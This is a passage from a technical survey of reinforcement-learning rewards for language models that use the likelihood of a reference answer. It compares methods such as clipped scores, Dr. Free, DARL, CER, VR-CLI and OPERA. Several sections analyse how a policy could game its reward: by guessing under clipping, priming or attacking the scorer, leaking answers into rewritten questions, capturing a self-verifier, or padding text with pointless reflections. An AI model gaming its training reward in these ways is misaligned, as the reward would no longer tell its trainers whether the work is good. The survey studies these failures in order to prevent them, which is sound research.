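Raw log-likelihood punished some useful forecasts severely. Suppose the true ending is "X + A + B" and the forecast was "X + B + A". The forecast makes the scorer expect B after "X +", so the true symbol, A, becomes very expensive. But the scorer recovers at the next symbol, giving B a probability of 0.993, compared with 0.644 when it had no forecast. To limit the damage from single tokens, Ranard replaces every token's log-probability below −2 with −2:

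$$\text{clipped score} = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a^*|} \max\big(\log p(a^*_t \mid x, f, a^*_{<t}),\, -2\big)$$

Here $x$ is the visible text that the scorer reads, $f$ is the forecast and $a^*$ is the true ending. The floor corresponds to a probability of about 0.14. Clipping changed the sign of some results. Forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, lowered the raw log-likelihood under both scorers but raised the clipped score, compared with an equal amount of nearby text from the paper. The larger models ranked in the same order under every softened score that Ranard tried.

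A policy trained on the clipped score could learn to guess whenever it is unsure. Suppose ten tokens are equally likely to come next. If the scorer gives each a probability of 0.1, the raw score is −2.30 and the clipped score is −2. If the forecast instead picks one token at random and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.99, the average raw score falls to −6.12, but the average clipped score rises to −1.80, because a wrong guess is also clipped to −2. This matters little in a fixed benchmark, where nobody trains the forecaster on the score.

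#### Forecasts against nearby text

With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, forecasts from GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting beat an equal length of nearby text by 0.201 per token on the clipped score. The lead was 0.184 for Claude Opus 4.7 at a medium setting and 0.108 for GPT-5.4 nano at its highest. With Kimi K2.6 as the scorer, the leads were smaller but the order was the same. Each model did better with more reasoning, but GPT-5.5 already beat the nearby text by 0.166 with reasoning switched off, so most of its lead did not depend on written reasoning. Ranard acknowledges that the benchmark tests both mathematical inference and knowledge of how such papers are written.

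The controls used about half of the endings. Besides the equal length of nearby text, one control gave the scorer three times as much. For the strongest control, Ranard fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict endings from nearby text alone, using other papers. A forecast can prime a scorer only through the words it contains, whereas fine-tuning changes the scorer's weights, so this control should capture most of what general priming could achieve. The gains over a scorer with no forecast were:

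| What the scorer had | Gain in clipped score per token |
|---|---|
| Nearby text, equal length | 0.096 |
| Nearby text, triple length | 0.164 |
| Nearby text, after fine-tuning | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 |
| The true ending | 0.569 |

The fine-tuned control covered only 220 endings, and on those GPT-5.5's forecasts beat it by 0.082, with a standard error of 0.013. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts did not beat it, although they had beaten nearby text of equal length. The table also shows that comparing against a no-reasoning baseline rules out few other explanations for a gain. Triple-length nearby text predicts nothing, yet its gain over no forecast was more than half of GPT-5.5's.

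Ranard did not use reinforcement learning, and the forecasters never saw their scores, so they could not learn to exploit the scorer. The fine-tuned control also leaves two attacks untested. A policy could add scorer-specific priming to a genuine forecast, or find odd strings that affect the scorer in ways no ordinary fine-tuning would reproduce. Ranard suggests testing these attacks by optimizing the text directly against a frozen scorer.

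The signal was weaker for longer passages that mixed prose and equations. GPT-5.5's lead over nearby text was about 0.035 on the first 50 tokens and 0.01 on the first 400, and extra reasoning no longer helped consistently. Priming can more easily outweigh real prediction when the lead is small.

### Subtracting the best shortcut

Ranard's controls measure shortcuts after the fact, but a reward can also subtract them during training. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, do this for a model that writes practice questions for search agents. Each question should require several passages from an encyclopedia. The reward starts from

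$$g = L(\text{all passages}) - \max_{s \in S} L(s)$$

where $L$ is the log-likelihood per token that a scorer gives the reference answer after reading the question and the text in brackets, and $S$ is a set of shortcuts. The shortcuts are to read nothing, only the starting passage, only the result of one search, or any single passage from the chain. Negative values count as zero, and a smooth cap limits large ones.

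Suppose the answer's log-likelihood per token is −0.2 with all the passages, −3.0 with none and −0.4 with the starting passage alone. The question's gain is 2.8 over a baseline without passages, but only 0.2 over the best shortcut, because the starting passage alone makes the answer almost as likely as all the passages do.

Qian and colleagues then had a judge model try each shortcut on 100 questions from each method. Dr. Zero is an earlier method that rewards difficult questions. The method in the middle row uses the same chains of linked passages as Dr. Free, but rewards difficulty.

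| Questions from | Answerable with no passage (%) | With the starting passage (%) | With one search (%) | With any single passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17 | 81 | 65 | 88 |
| Linked passages, difficulty reward | 48 | 20 | 45 | 51 |
| Dr. Free | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison, and the improvement is still large. However, the audit covers only the shortcuts that the reward already penalized, so the questions might allow others. The results also depended on which shortcuts the reward included. A 3-billion-parameter search agent trained on the questions answered 37.5% of test questions exactly when the reward used the full set. Leaving the starting passage out of the set reduced this to 31.6%, below the 34.3% that the difficulty reward achieved.

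Dr. Free rewards the writing of questions, so its idea would have to be adapted for reasoning traces. A shortcut shared by all traces on a question would cancel out, as the no-reasoning baseline does. The shortcuts would have to come from each trace itself, such as its last line alone, or its remarks about format without the working. A trace would get no reward if its last line predicted the reference answer as well as the whole trace did. That would penalize stated guesses, but also sound traces that end by stating their conclusion, unless the trainer removed the conclusion first.

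### Penalizing leaked answers

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that other models answer them correctly. The rewriter earns a reward of 1 if the other model's answer is right. It could cheat by solving the problem and putting the answer in the rewritten question, so a separate judge model measures the perplexity of the reference answer before and after the rewrite. If the perplexity falls by more than a factor of five, the rewriter loses a point.

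The test can catch leaks that a search for the answer string would miss. For a problem whose answer is 7, the judge's perplexity was 35.8 for the original question and 2.05 after a rewrite containing "The answer equals $2^3 - 1$", a ratio of 17.5. Rewriting "What is 1+1?" as "Compute the sum of 1 and 1" gave a ratio of 1.17, because the answer was already predictable from the original question. A threshold of five caught about 87% of deliberately planted leaks.

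This penalty discourages what a likelihood reward encourages, which is text that makes the reference answer more probable. In the earlier multiplication example, the line "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" raised the probability of 408 from 0.05 to 0.9. If 408 is one token, its perplexity falls by a factor of 18, slightly more than for the leak about $2^3 - 1$. The penalty makes sense for a rewriter, which should clarify the question without solving it, but it would penalize valid calculations along with leaks in a reasoning trace.

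### Evidence of gaming during training

When Zhou, Cheng and colleagues removed the penalty in their rewriting experiment, validation accuracy rose quickly at first but declined late in training, which they attribute to leaked answers. Across three models and two tests, final accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.2 points lower without the penalty. The reward depended on whether another model answered correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about policies that score themselves.

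Some models trained with likelihood rewards have produced bad text, such as the invalid calculator calls in Hu and colleagues' PPO run and the gibberish in some NOVER runs. But the scorer was fixed in the PPO run and lagged behind the policy in the NOVER runs, so neither example isolates the effect of a policy scoring itself.

The closest design comes from image generation. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) compares a frozen scorer with one that shares the generator's changing weights, training the same part of the generator in both cases. It defines capture as the model's own score rising while the average score from outside judges falls. It also tests refreshing the scorer on the current model's own labels and freezing it again, and the peaks in agreement fell over five rounds. Periodic refreshing may therefore let errors accumulate, although images and written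 reasoning could behave differently.

A policy's own probabilities can indicate answer quality when training does not reward them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a per-token difference in log-probabilities from the policy during four runs on medical and scientific questions. Within each run, this difference correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the ratings of an outside panel and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that quality had started to fall. The paper uses the policy's probabilities only to decide when to stop training. If training rewarded them directly, the policy could learn to raise them without improving its answers.

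There is therefore little direct evidence about self-scored likelihood rewards. None of these experiments trains a language model on its own probability of a reference answer and also checks the same traces with an outside scorer throughout the run. This check would take fairly little compute, since a frozen copy of the initial model could score the reference answers after training, with and without the reasoning traces saved during the run.

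## Wrong references and questions with many acceptable answers

Even an unbiased scorer measures only how probable the reference answer is, and some reference answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites error rates of 11% for the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the step labels in PRM800K. Other references are incomplete, or less accurate than what the policy writes. One training question in the *DARL* paper asks for the wavelength of a photon that raises a system's energy by 8 electronvolts. The reference is 154.55 nm, but the true value is 154.98 nm, so two trained models that answered 155 nm and $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$ m were closer than the reference. A likelihood reward still favours traces that make "154.55" probable.

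### What the reward does with a wrong reference

Suppose the data set gives 398 instead of 408 as the answer to "What is 17 × 24?" If the policy sometimes makes the mistake that leads to 398, every likelihood reward will reinforce that mistake. If it never does, the choice of reward matters more. A complete, sound trace might give 398 a probability of 0.0001, while a trace that stops before the final addition might give it 0.01. The probability reward differs by only 0.0099 between the two traces, but the log-probability reward differs by 4.6, which strongly favours the trace that reaches no conclusion.

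The answer term differs in the same way, because VeriFree weights it by the reference's probability, while log-probability methods usually give it full weight. Using the plain probability therefore gives some protection against references that are very improbable under the policy, but little against plausible mistakes. GRPO removes much of this protection because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges even tiny reward differences between traces.

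A policy can learn to answer correctly even if some references in the data set are wrong, as long as most are right. Suppose that for some kind of question, 80% of references are right and 20% contain the same mistake, and that the policy cannot predict which are wrong. As in the earlier example of an answer that is right 70% of the time, a probability reward then trains the policy to always give the correct answer. A log-probability reward trains it to make the mistake 20% of the time, although its most likely answer is still right. But if the policy sees the same questions often enough to memorise them, both rewards are highest when it gives each wrong reference with certainty.

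### Evidence from pass-or-fail rewards

*Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies published up to September 2026, but its discussion of likelihood rewards includes no experiment with wrong references. The nearest evidence comes from 0/1 rewards. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on references taken from the model's own wrong answers. Earlier work with the same data had suggested that such references do little harm. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong references and found that eight were right, either because the question had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. With help from GPT-5 models, they removed 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong references.

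Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with correct references when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With entirely wrong references, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Random integers were worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, possibly because matches with a random number are rare and GRPO therefore gives them very large advantages. A single match among 16 attempts has an advantage of about 3.9, regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

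Zhu and Kang also tested natural errors in BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples. Five models trained on the original examples had 5–12% lower accuracy than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

These results probably apply to VeriFree on short answers, because its reward equals the average exact-match verdict for any string used as the reference, right or wrong. Log-probability rewards might do worse with random references, since they give full weight to answers that the policy finds very improbable.

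*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes wrong references by whether the policy can produce them. If the policy never produces a wrong reference, the reference is *inactive*: every attempt gets a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the policy sometimes produces it, the reference is *active*, and training reinforces the mistake. Under a log-probability reward, no wrong reference is inactive, because a language model gives every string some probability, and this probability differs between reasoning traces.

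Even inactive references lowered accuracy under 0/1 rewards. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on six mathematics tests when a tenth of its 800 training questions had them, and 36.1% when half did. Yang, Zhu and colleagues also observed that accuracy rises early in training on both correctly and wrongly labelled questions, but later falls behind on the wrongly labelled ones. Their remedy replaces a reference with the policy's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and its share of the attempts is growing. This raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9% when half the questions had inactive references. A likelihood method could do the same, but it would have to sample and compare answers, which it otherwise avoids.

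*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports more tolerance of wrong labels. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science improved on other questions despite wrong labels. Qwen models trained on graph problems and Llama models trained on mathematics got worse once at least half of the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve however many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising the labels.

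Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from mixing two kinds of error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) analyses a checker that errs at random. If it accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average observed reward $\tilde r$ depends on the true reward $r$ through

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r$$

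With random error rates of 10% and 20%, right answers still earn 0.7 more than wrong ones on average, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. When a reference is wrong, however, every attempt at the question is scored against the same wrong text, so more attempts do not average out the error. Zhu and Kang tested a correction that assumes random errors, along with several other algorithms, on data in which half the references were wrong. None did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that only rechecking the references has worked.

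### Three good answers and one reference

A reference can also be right but only one of several good answers. Suppose a question has three good answers, and the people who write references choose them in proportions $f = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. If the policy gives them probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, its expected probability reward is

$$\sum_i f_i\,p_i = 0.4\,p_1 + 0.3\,p_2 + 0.3\,p_3 \;\le\; 0.4$$

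This is an average of the three proportions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It reaches 0.4 only when $p_1 = 1$. The expected log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i f_i \log p_i = -H(f) - \mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(f)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $p = f$. The log-probability reward is therefore highest when the policy matches the proportions.

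| Policy's probabilities | Expected probability | Expected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.400 | −∞ |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.390 | −1.84 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.340 | −1.09 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 | −1.10 |

A verifier that accepts all three answers would give every policy in the table a perfect score. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answers are acceptable, so the numbers would be the same if the third were a common mistake. The log-probability reward therefore preserves minority answers whether they are right or wrong, and the probability reward eliminates them.

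The usual log-probability reward also discourages a trace from settling on one good answer, even when the policy as a whole produces the answers in the right proportions. Suppose 40% of traces lead to the first answer and 30% to each of the others, and every trace gives its own answer a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The policy as a whole then matches the proportions almost exactly. But the reward scores each trace separately, usually against a reference answer that the trace did not lead to. The average reward is therefore −3.05, compared with −1.09 for traces that leave all three answers open. JEPO has less of this problem because, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain, it targets the logarithm of the average probability over traces. By that measure, the traces that settle on one answer also score −1.09.

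All of this assumes that the references vary, but most data sets supply one fixed reference per question. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) describes training on one reference as targeting a distribution that puts all probability on that reference. In that case, $f$ is (1, 0, 0), and both rewards are highest when the policy always gives the reference. Yang and colleagues note that a perplexity reward can measure support for one continuation of a story without assuming that it is the only valid one. Training on the reward still raises the probability of that continuation only.

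Similar questions in the training data can restore the variety. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 customer complaints about late parcels, where 400 reference replies open with an apology, 300 with a question and 300 with an explanation. If nothing in a complaint predicts which opening its reply uses, a policy trained on log-probability will learn to use all three in about those proportions, while one trained on probability will always apologise. This benefit of log-probability disappears if the policy memorises which reply belongs to which complaint, or if the data contain no similar questions.

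### How far one reference goes for short answers

Zhou and colleagues argue that a single reference gives VeriFree enough learning signal even when several answers are valid. They can point out that VeriFree performs about as well as a model verifier, and that equivalent answers to mathematics problems helped only slightly in the earlier test. But both results come from training on short answers, which leave little room for different wordings.

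The paper plots the improvement from adding equivalent answers but gives no numbers. The added answers were limited to forms that a larger model wrote and the program Math-Verify recognised. Math-Verify may have missed some equivalent answers, since *Checking the Checkers* reports that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers rewritten in equivalent forms. The test of equivalent answers also doesn't cover questions whose acceptable answers differ in substance.

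The runs in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* suggest a somewhat larger cost. After training on 7,500 mathematics problems, the average scores on four mathematics tests were:

| Reward | 4B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| VeriFree | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Rules that accept equivalent answers | 47.9 | 51.5 |

VeriFree scored 2.4 points below the rule-based method at both sizes. The methods differ in more than their treatment of equivalent answers, so this gap is only a rough estimate of how much relying on a single reference lowers the score.

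### DARL's allowance for different answers

*DARL*, from January 2026, tries to stop the policy from settling on the reference's exact wording. It starts from RLPR's reward, the average token probability of the reference, and also has the policy write an answer $a$ of its own after the trace. Let $m(a)$ be the average token probability of an answer after that trace. The reward is

$$R = \alpha\, m(a^*) + \beta\, \Delta\; \mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta \le \frac{m(a^*)}{\gamma}\right], \qquad \Delta = \max\big(m(a^*) - m(a),\, 0\big)$$

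where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The default settings are $\alpha = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$. The policy earns a bonus for writing an answer that is somewhat less probable than the reference, as long as the gap is at most a tenth of the reference's score. The paper reasons that if the two answers are almost equally probable after the same trace, they probably agree. Tying the limit to $m(a^*)$ allows more variation once the policy can already produce the reference.

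Similar probabilities are weak evidence that two answers agree. If an inconclusive trace gives "No" a probability of 0.50 and "Yes" 0.46, the gap of 0.04 is within the limit of 0.05, so the contradictory answer gets the bonus. If a sound trace gives "8/5" a probability of 0.05 and "1.6" 0.90, the gap exceeds the limit, so $\Delta$ is zero and the correct alternative gets no bonus. With the default settings, the bonus is also at most a thousandth of $m(a^*)$, so it can affect training only when the traces for a question otherwise score almost the same.

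The experiments used RLPR's training set. With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning tests, compared with 50.0% for RLPR. Most of that difference came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, DARL averaged 46.5% and RLPR 37.0%. With Llama 3.1 8B, DARL averaged 38.2% on the reasoning tests and 43.5% on the others, compared with 38.1% and 37.0% for RLPR.

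The paper's own ablation shows that the bonus accounts for only part of the 9.5-point lead with Qwen. Three of the seven tests appear in both comparisons:

| Run | Logic puzzles | HumanEval+ | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR, from the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| DARL without the bonus | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 59.2 |
| DARL with a fixed limit on the gap | 43.0 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.0 |
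| Full DARL | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 62.6 |

Without the bonus, DARL's formula reduces to RLPR's, yet DARL without the bonus beat the RLPR model by 6.4 points, so their training or testing must have differed in some other way. The bonus adds 3.4 points. The RLPR model also scored higher on HumanEval+ (59.1%) than on HumanEval (56.7%), which looks odd because HumanEval+ runs stricter tests on the same problems. Adding DARL's bonus to VeriFree raised VeriFree's average on the seven tests from 43.6% to 44.8%.

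To measure diversity, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 reword the reference answers, and people confirmed that a sample of 2,000 rewordings kept the meaning. DARL gave both the rewordings and the original references a higher likelihood than RLPR did, so the result on the rewordings may partly reflect a policy that answers better in general. Rewordings of one answer also can't show whether the policy considers different answers.

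### Scoring the answer the policy produced

*Conditional Expectation Reward* (CER), from March 2026, gives credit to the produced answer. The policy writes several traces and answers. An answer scores highly if the traces that tend to produce it also make the reference probable:

$$\rho(a, a^*) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, a)}\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)\big] \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid q, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid q, z_j)}$$

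The average runs over the traces that the policy could have written before answering $a$. To estimate it, the trainer takes $M$ traces written from the question alone and weights each by how probable it makes $a$. The scorer doesn't read $a$ when it predicts the reference. Take three traces for $5x - 3 = 5$, with invented probabilities:

| Answer | After trace 1 | After trace 2 | After faulty trace 3 | CER |
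|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/5 (the reference) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 2/5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The answer "1.6" earns almost as much reward as the reference because the same traces lead to both. An exact-match checker would have given it no reward. In the paper's example, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference is "No". The policy's 16 answers used ten different wordings, including "Quantum physics is not deterministic", and all earned positive rewards.

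The paper proves that the average of CER over the policy's answers equals the average exact-match reward. Averaging over traces given an answer, and then over answers, is the same as averaging over all traces, which gives the probability of the reference. But CER treats the reward as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so the update still makes "1.6" more probable whenever its score is above the baseline. If the trainer differentiated the whole expression, it would recover the exact-match gradient, and "1.6" would lose this advantage.

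CER also rewards some wrong answers. For a question about how many multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3, the reference answer is 14. The answer 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. The score for 13 shows only that 14 was still fairly probable after the traces that led to 13. The paper attributes this score to 13 being close to 14, but the formula does not compare numbers. If every trace left "Yes" and "No" equally probable, both answers would earn the same reward.

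The researchers trained Qwen3 base models on 50,000 university-level questions from outside mathematics, or on the 7,500 mathematics problems. The averages below add two columns to the earlier comparison with VeriFree, over the same six tests:

| Training data | Model | Exact match (%) | Equivalence rules (%) | Model verifier (%) | CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 4B | 46.5 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 48.7 |
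| | 8B | 49.5 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| Mathematics | 4B | 40.5 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.6 |
| | 8B | 44.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 50.8 |

CER beat the best checker by 1.0 and 0.5 points after general training and fell just short of rule-based checking after mathematical training. It beat exact match by more, 2.2 to 7.1 points, which fits the idea that it recovers credit for equivalent answers. The results also depended on $M$, the number of traces in the estimate. With $M = 1$, the weights cancel and the score no longer depends on the produced answer. Increasing $M$ from 1 to 16 raised the 4B model's average after general training from 46.4% to 48.7%, but also raised training time from 47.0 to 67.4 hours.

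CER works best when a trace determines the substance of an answer but not its wording. It gives much less credit to good answers that come from different reasoning. If the question is how to cut a city's traffic, one trace might lead to "charge drivers at rush hour" and another to "build a tram line". If the reference is the tram line, it will have little probability after traces that argue for the charge, so the charge will receive almost no reward, however good the argument. CER also does not correct wrong references. If the reference for 17 × 24 were 398, the correct answer, 408, would score highly only if the traces leading to it also made 398 probable.

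## Long-form and creative writing

The next chapter of a novel could be written well in countless ways, but the data set contains only the version the author wrote. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used that version as the reference answer to train a model that plans chapters.

### Predicting the next chapter

The model starts from a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the text of the previous chapter and a synopsis of the next chapter. The synopsis is on average about 7% as long as the chapter. One synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." The main events are therefore settled in advance, and the model mostly controls how they are told.

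Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels published in 2024 or later to reduce the risk that a model had memorised them. A scorer that had memorised a chapter would assign it a high probability whatever the plan, or with no plan at all. Llama 3.3, which wrote the sketches, summaries and character notes, has training data that ends in December 2023. The Qwen 2.5 models used for planning and scoring were released during 2024, so their training data could have included some of the novels, but Gurung and Lapata found little evidence of this. They split the novels into 22 for training, four for validation and four for testing, so that a planner could not do well on the test by learning one book's style or plot. This gave 1,004 training chapters and 181 test chapters.

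### A planner and a frozen scorer

Training changes only the planner, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that reasons about the story and ends with a detailed plan. A second copy stays frozen. During training, it computes the perplexity of the author's chapter with and without the plan, and in the tests it writes a chapter from the plan. The percentage improvement is

$$I = 100 \times \left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(a^* \mid q, \hat p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(a^* \mid q)}\right]$$

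where $a^*$ is the author's chapter, $q$ is the story information, $\hat p$ is the plan and PPL is the perplexity per token. Thresholds turn the improvement into a reward:

| Improvement in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

Gurung and Lapata call the method Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI), although nothing in it verifies a chapter.

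The lowest threshold, a 0.05% improvement in perplexity, is easy to pass. In a chapter of 2,500 tokens, it requires adding only 1.25 to the log-probability of the whole text, which a plan can do by raising the probability of one token, such as a surname, from 0.2 to 0.8. The low threshold was still useful because the average plan made perplexity 0.06% worse before training, and a stricter reward would have given the planner almost nothing to learn from.

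The thresholds also make the no-plan baseline matter, because it determines which reward band a plan falls into, whereas in RLP it cancels when the trainer compares traces. If all 16 plans for a chapter improve perplexity by between 1.1% and 1.9%, they all earn 0.9 and the planner learns nothing from that chapter.

An empty plan earns 0, the same as a harmful one, so the planner gains nothing by writing less. This may help explain why it kept reasoning, averaging 777 words before training and 796 after. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs on long answers, the models could raise the reward by shortening a harmful trace, and the traces almost vanished.

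### What readers preferred

Gurung and Lapata recruited readers who work in creative writing and showed them the story information with two generated chapters. Each comparison covered 20 pairs, five from each test novel, with one reader per pair. The baselines were the frozen model with no plan, the same model with a plan from an untrained planner, and a model fine-tuned directly on the authors' chapters. The overall preferences, converted from the paper's percentages, were:

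| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained planner, no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained planner, untrained planner | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Trained planner, fine-tuned model | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Untrained planner, no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Readers overwhelmingly preferred the trained planner to only one baseline, the fine-tuned model, although the paper describes the planner as "overwhelmingly preferred" to all three. The fine-tuned model was a weak baseline because its chapters became repetitive, and readers disliked them even after the researchers cut off the worst loops. The comparison with the untrained planner isolates the effect of the reward, and readers preferred the trained planner 11 to 6. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

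The trained planner beat the model with no plan 13 to 3 on creativity and 12 to 3 on language, but only 9 to 8 on plot, and it lost 8 to 7 on characters. The gain on plot may be small because both chapters in each pair followed the same synopsis. The language result is less secure because readers agreed little more than chance on language. When three readers judged the same pairs in a preliminary test, their agreement on language was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.21 for overall quality.

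The benefit was smaller with 3-billion-parameter models. Using the trained planner beat using no plan in 53% of the overall judgments that expressed a preference, and the trained planner lost to the untrained one on creativity and language.

The 7B planner's average improvement in perplexity varied by genre:

| Genre | Untrained planner (%) | Trained planner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68 | 1.68 |
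| Fantasy | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Romance | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Historical | −0.33 | 0.60 |

Gurung and Lapata conclude that reasoning helps most with science fiction. However, their test set has four novels, so a genre may consist of a single book, and some of the reader comparisons by genre use as few as five judgments.

Training also made the planner copy more of the story information, which supplied about 39% of the three-word sequences in its reasoning before training and about 70% afterwards. Repetition can help a weak scorer by bringing a relevant fact closer to the chapter, so part of the improvement in perplexity may come from reminders rather than new ideas about the story. A control like the one Ranard used for equations, with an extract from the source in place of the plan, would measure that part.

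### OPERA

VR-CLI gives one reward for a finished plan. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, published in June, also reward single moments of reconsideration in the reasoning that precedes a piece of writing. A step counts as a reflection if it contains a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think", and it counts as productive if it raises the log-likelihood of the reference response. With $n$ productive reflections, the reward for an open-ended task is

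$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{rank}} + 0.7\,\tanh(n/2)$$

Jiang and colleagues guard against long traces with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. One productive reflection gives a value of 0.46, two give 0.76 and four give 0.96, so further reflections add almost nothing. The function does not subtract anything for length.

An attempt's $R_{\text{rank}}$ is the share of the other 15 attempts at the same prompt for which the scorer gives the reference a lower probability. All 16 attempts are scored against the same reference, so its length cannot affect their order. Unlike most of the methods described so far, OPERA has the scorer read the policy's finished response before scoring the reference, so a response that shares the reference's content and wording tends to rank well.

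The count of productive reflections is easier to exploit because it ignores falls in likelihood and treats a tiny rise like a large one. Jiang and colleagues ignore the size of a rise to stop the policy from exploiting local fluctuations, but fluctuations alone can earn the reward. If a policy writes eight pointless reflections and each moves the likelihood slightly up or down at random, about four will count as productive.

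Before reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 20,000 reasoning traces from a larger Qwen model. At each reflection, that model had sampled several continuations, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest perplexity. This is the perplexity of the trace's own text, not of a reference. The results for Qwen3-8B on four writing benchmarks, where higher is better, were:

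| Model | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.8 | 37.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| After fine-tuning and OPERA | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| The same, reflection count only | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| The same, rank only | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Judge with a rubric instead | 32.5 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 76.4 |

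OPERA beat the rubric reward on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the fine-tuned model was at most 1.6 points on three of them and 7.8 on the fourth, HelloBench's generation task, where the paper reports standard deviations of about 10 for both models. With the reflection count alone, the model scored below the fine-tuned model on two benchmarks.

The paper's introduction also claims a 125% improvement for Llama 3.1 8B. That model's average over the four writing benchmarks and two other tests rose from 20.9 to 47.0, but fine-tuning alone had already brought it to 44.3. The percentage also means little because the average includes HelloBench scores, which are on a scale from −300 to 100, and moving that scale's zero point would change the percentage.

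Jiang and colleagues justify their reward by pointing to the biases of language-model judges, but such judges produced every writing score in the table. A judge also selected the writing prompts for reinforcement learning. On a sample of 50 prompts, the likelihood ranking had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the preferences of GPT-4o, acting as a judge. This is moderate agreement, and it does not show whether human readers would agree with the ranking.

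### When a judge's score rises and people disagree

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next reply in an everyday conversation between two speakers. They made 76,052 training examples by cutting each conversation in the DailyDialog collection after every turn. They compared four training setups, in which the reward came either from a judge or from the log-probability of the real reply, and the model either wrote a thought first or answered directly. They also asked people about the results.

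The judge, another copy of the same 3B model, scored from 0 to 1 how close a reply was in meaning to the real one and, on the same scale, whether it contained all the same information. Training on log-probability without a thought is supervised fine-tuning. With a thought, it uses the single-trace Jensen bound, a simpler version of the bound that JEPO applied to proofs.

Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply:

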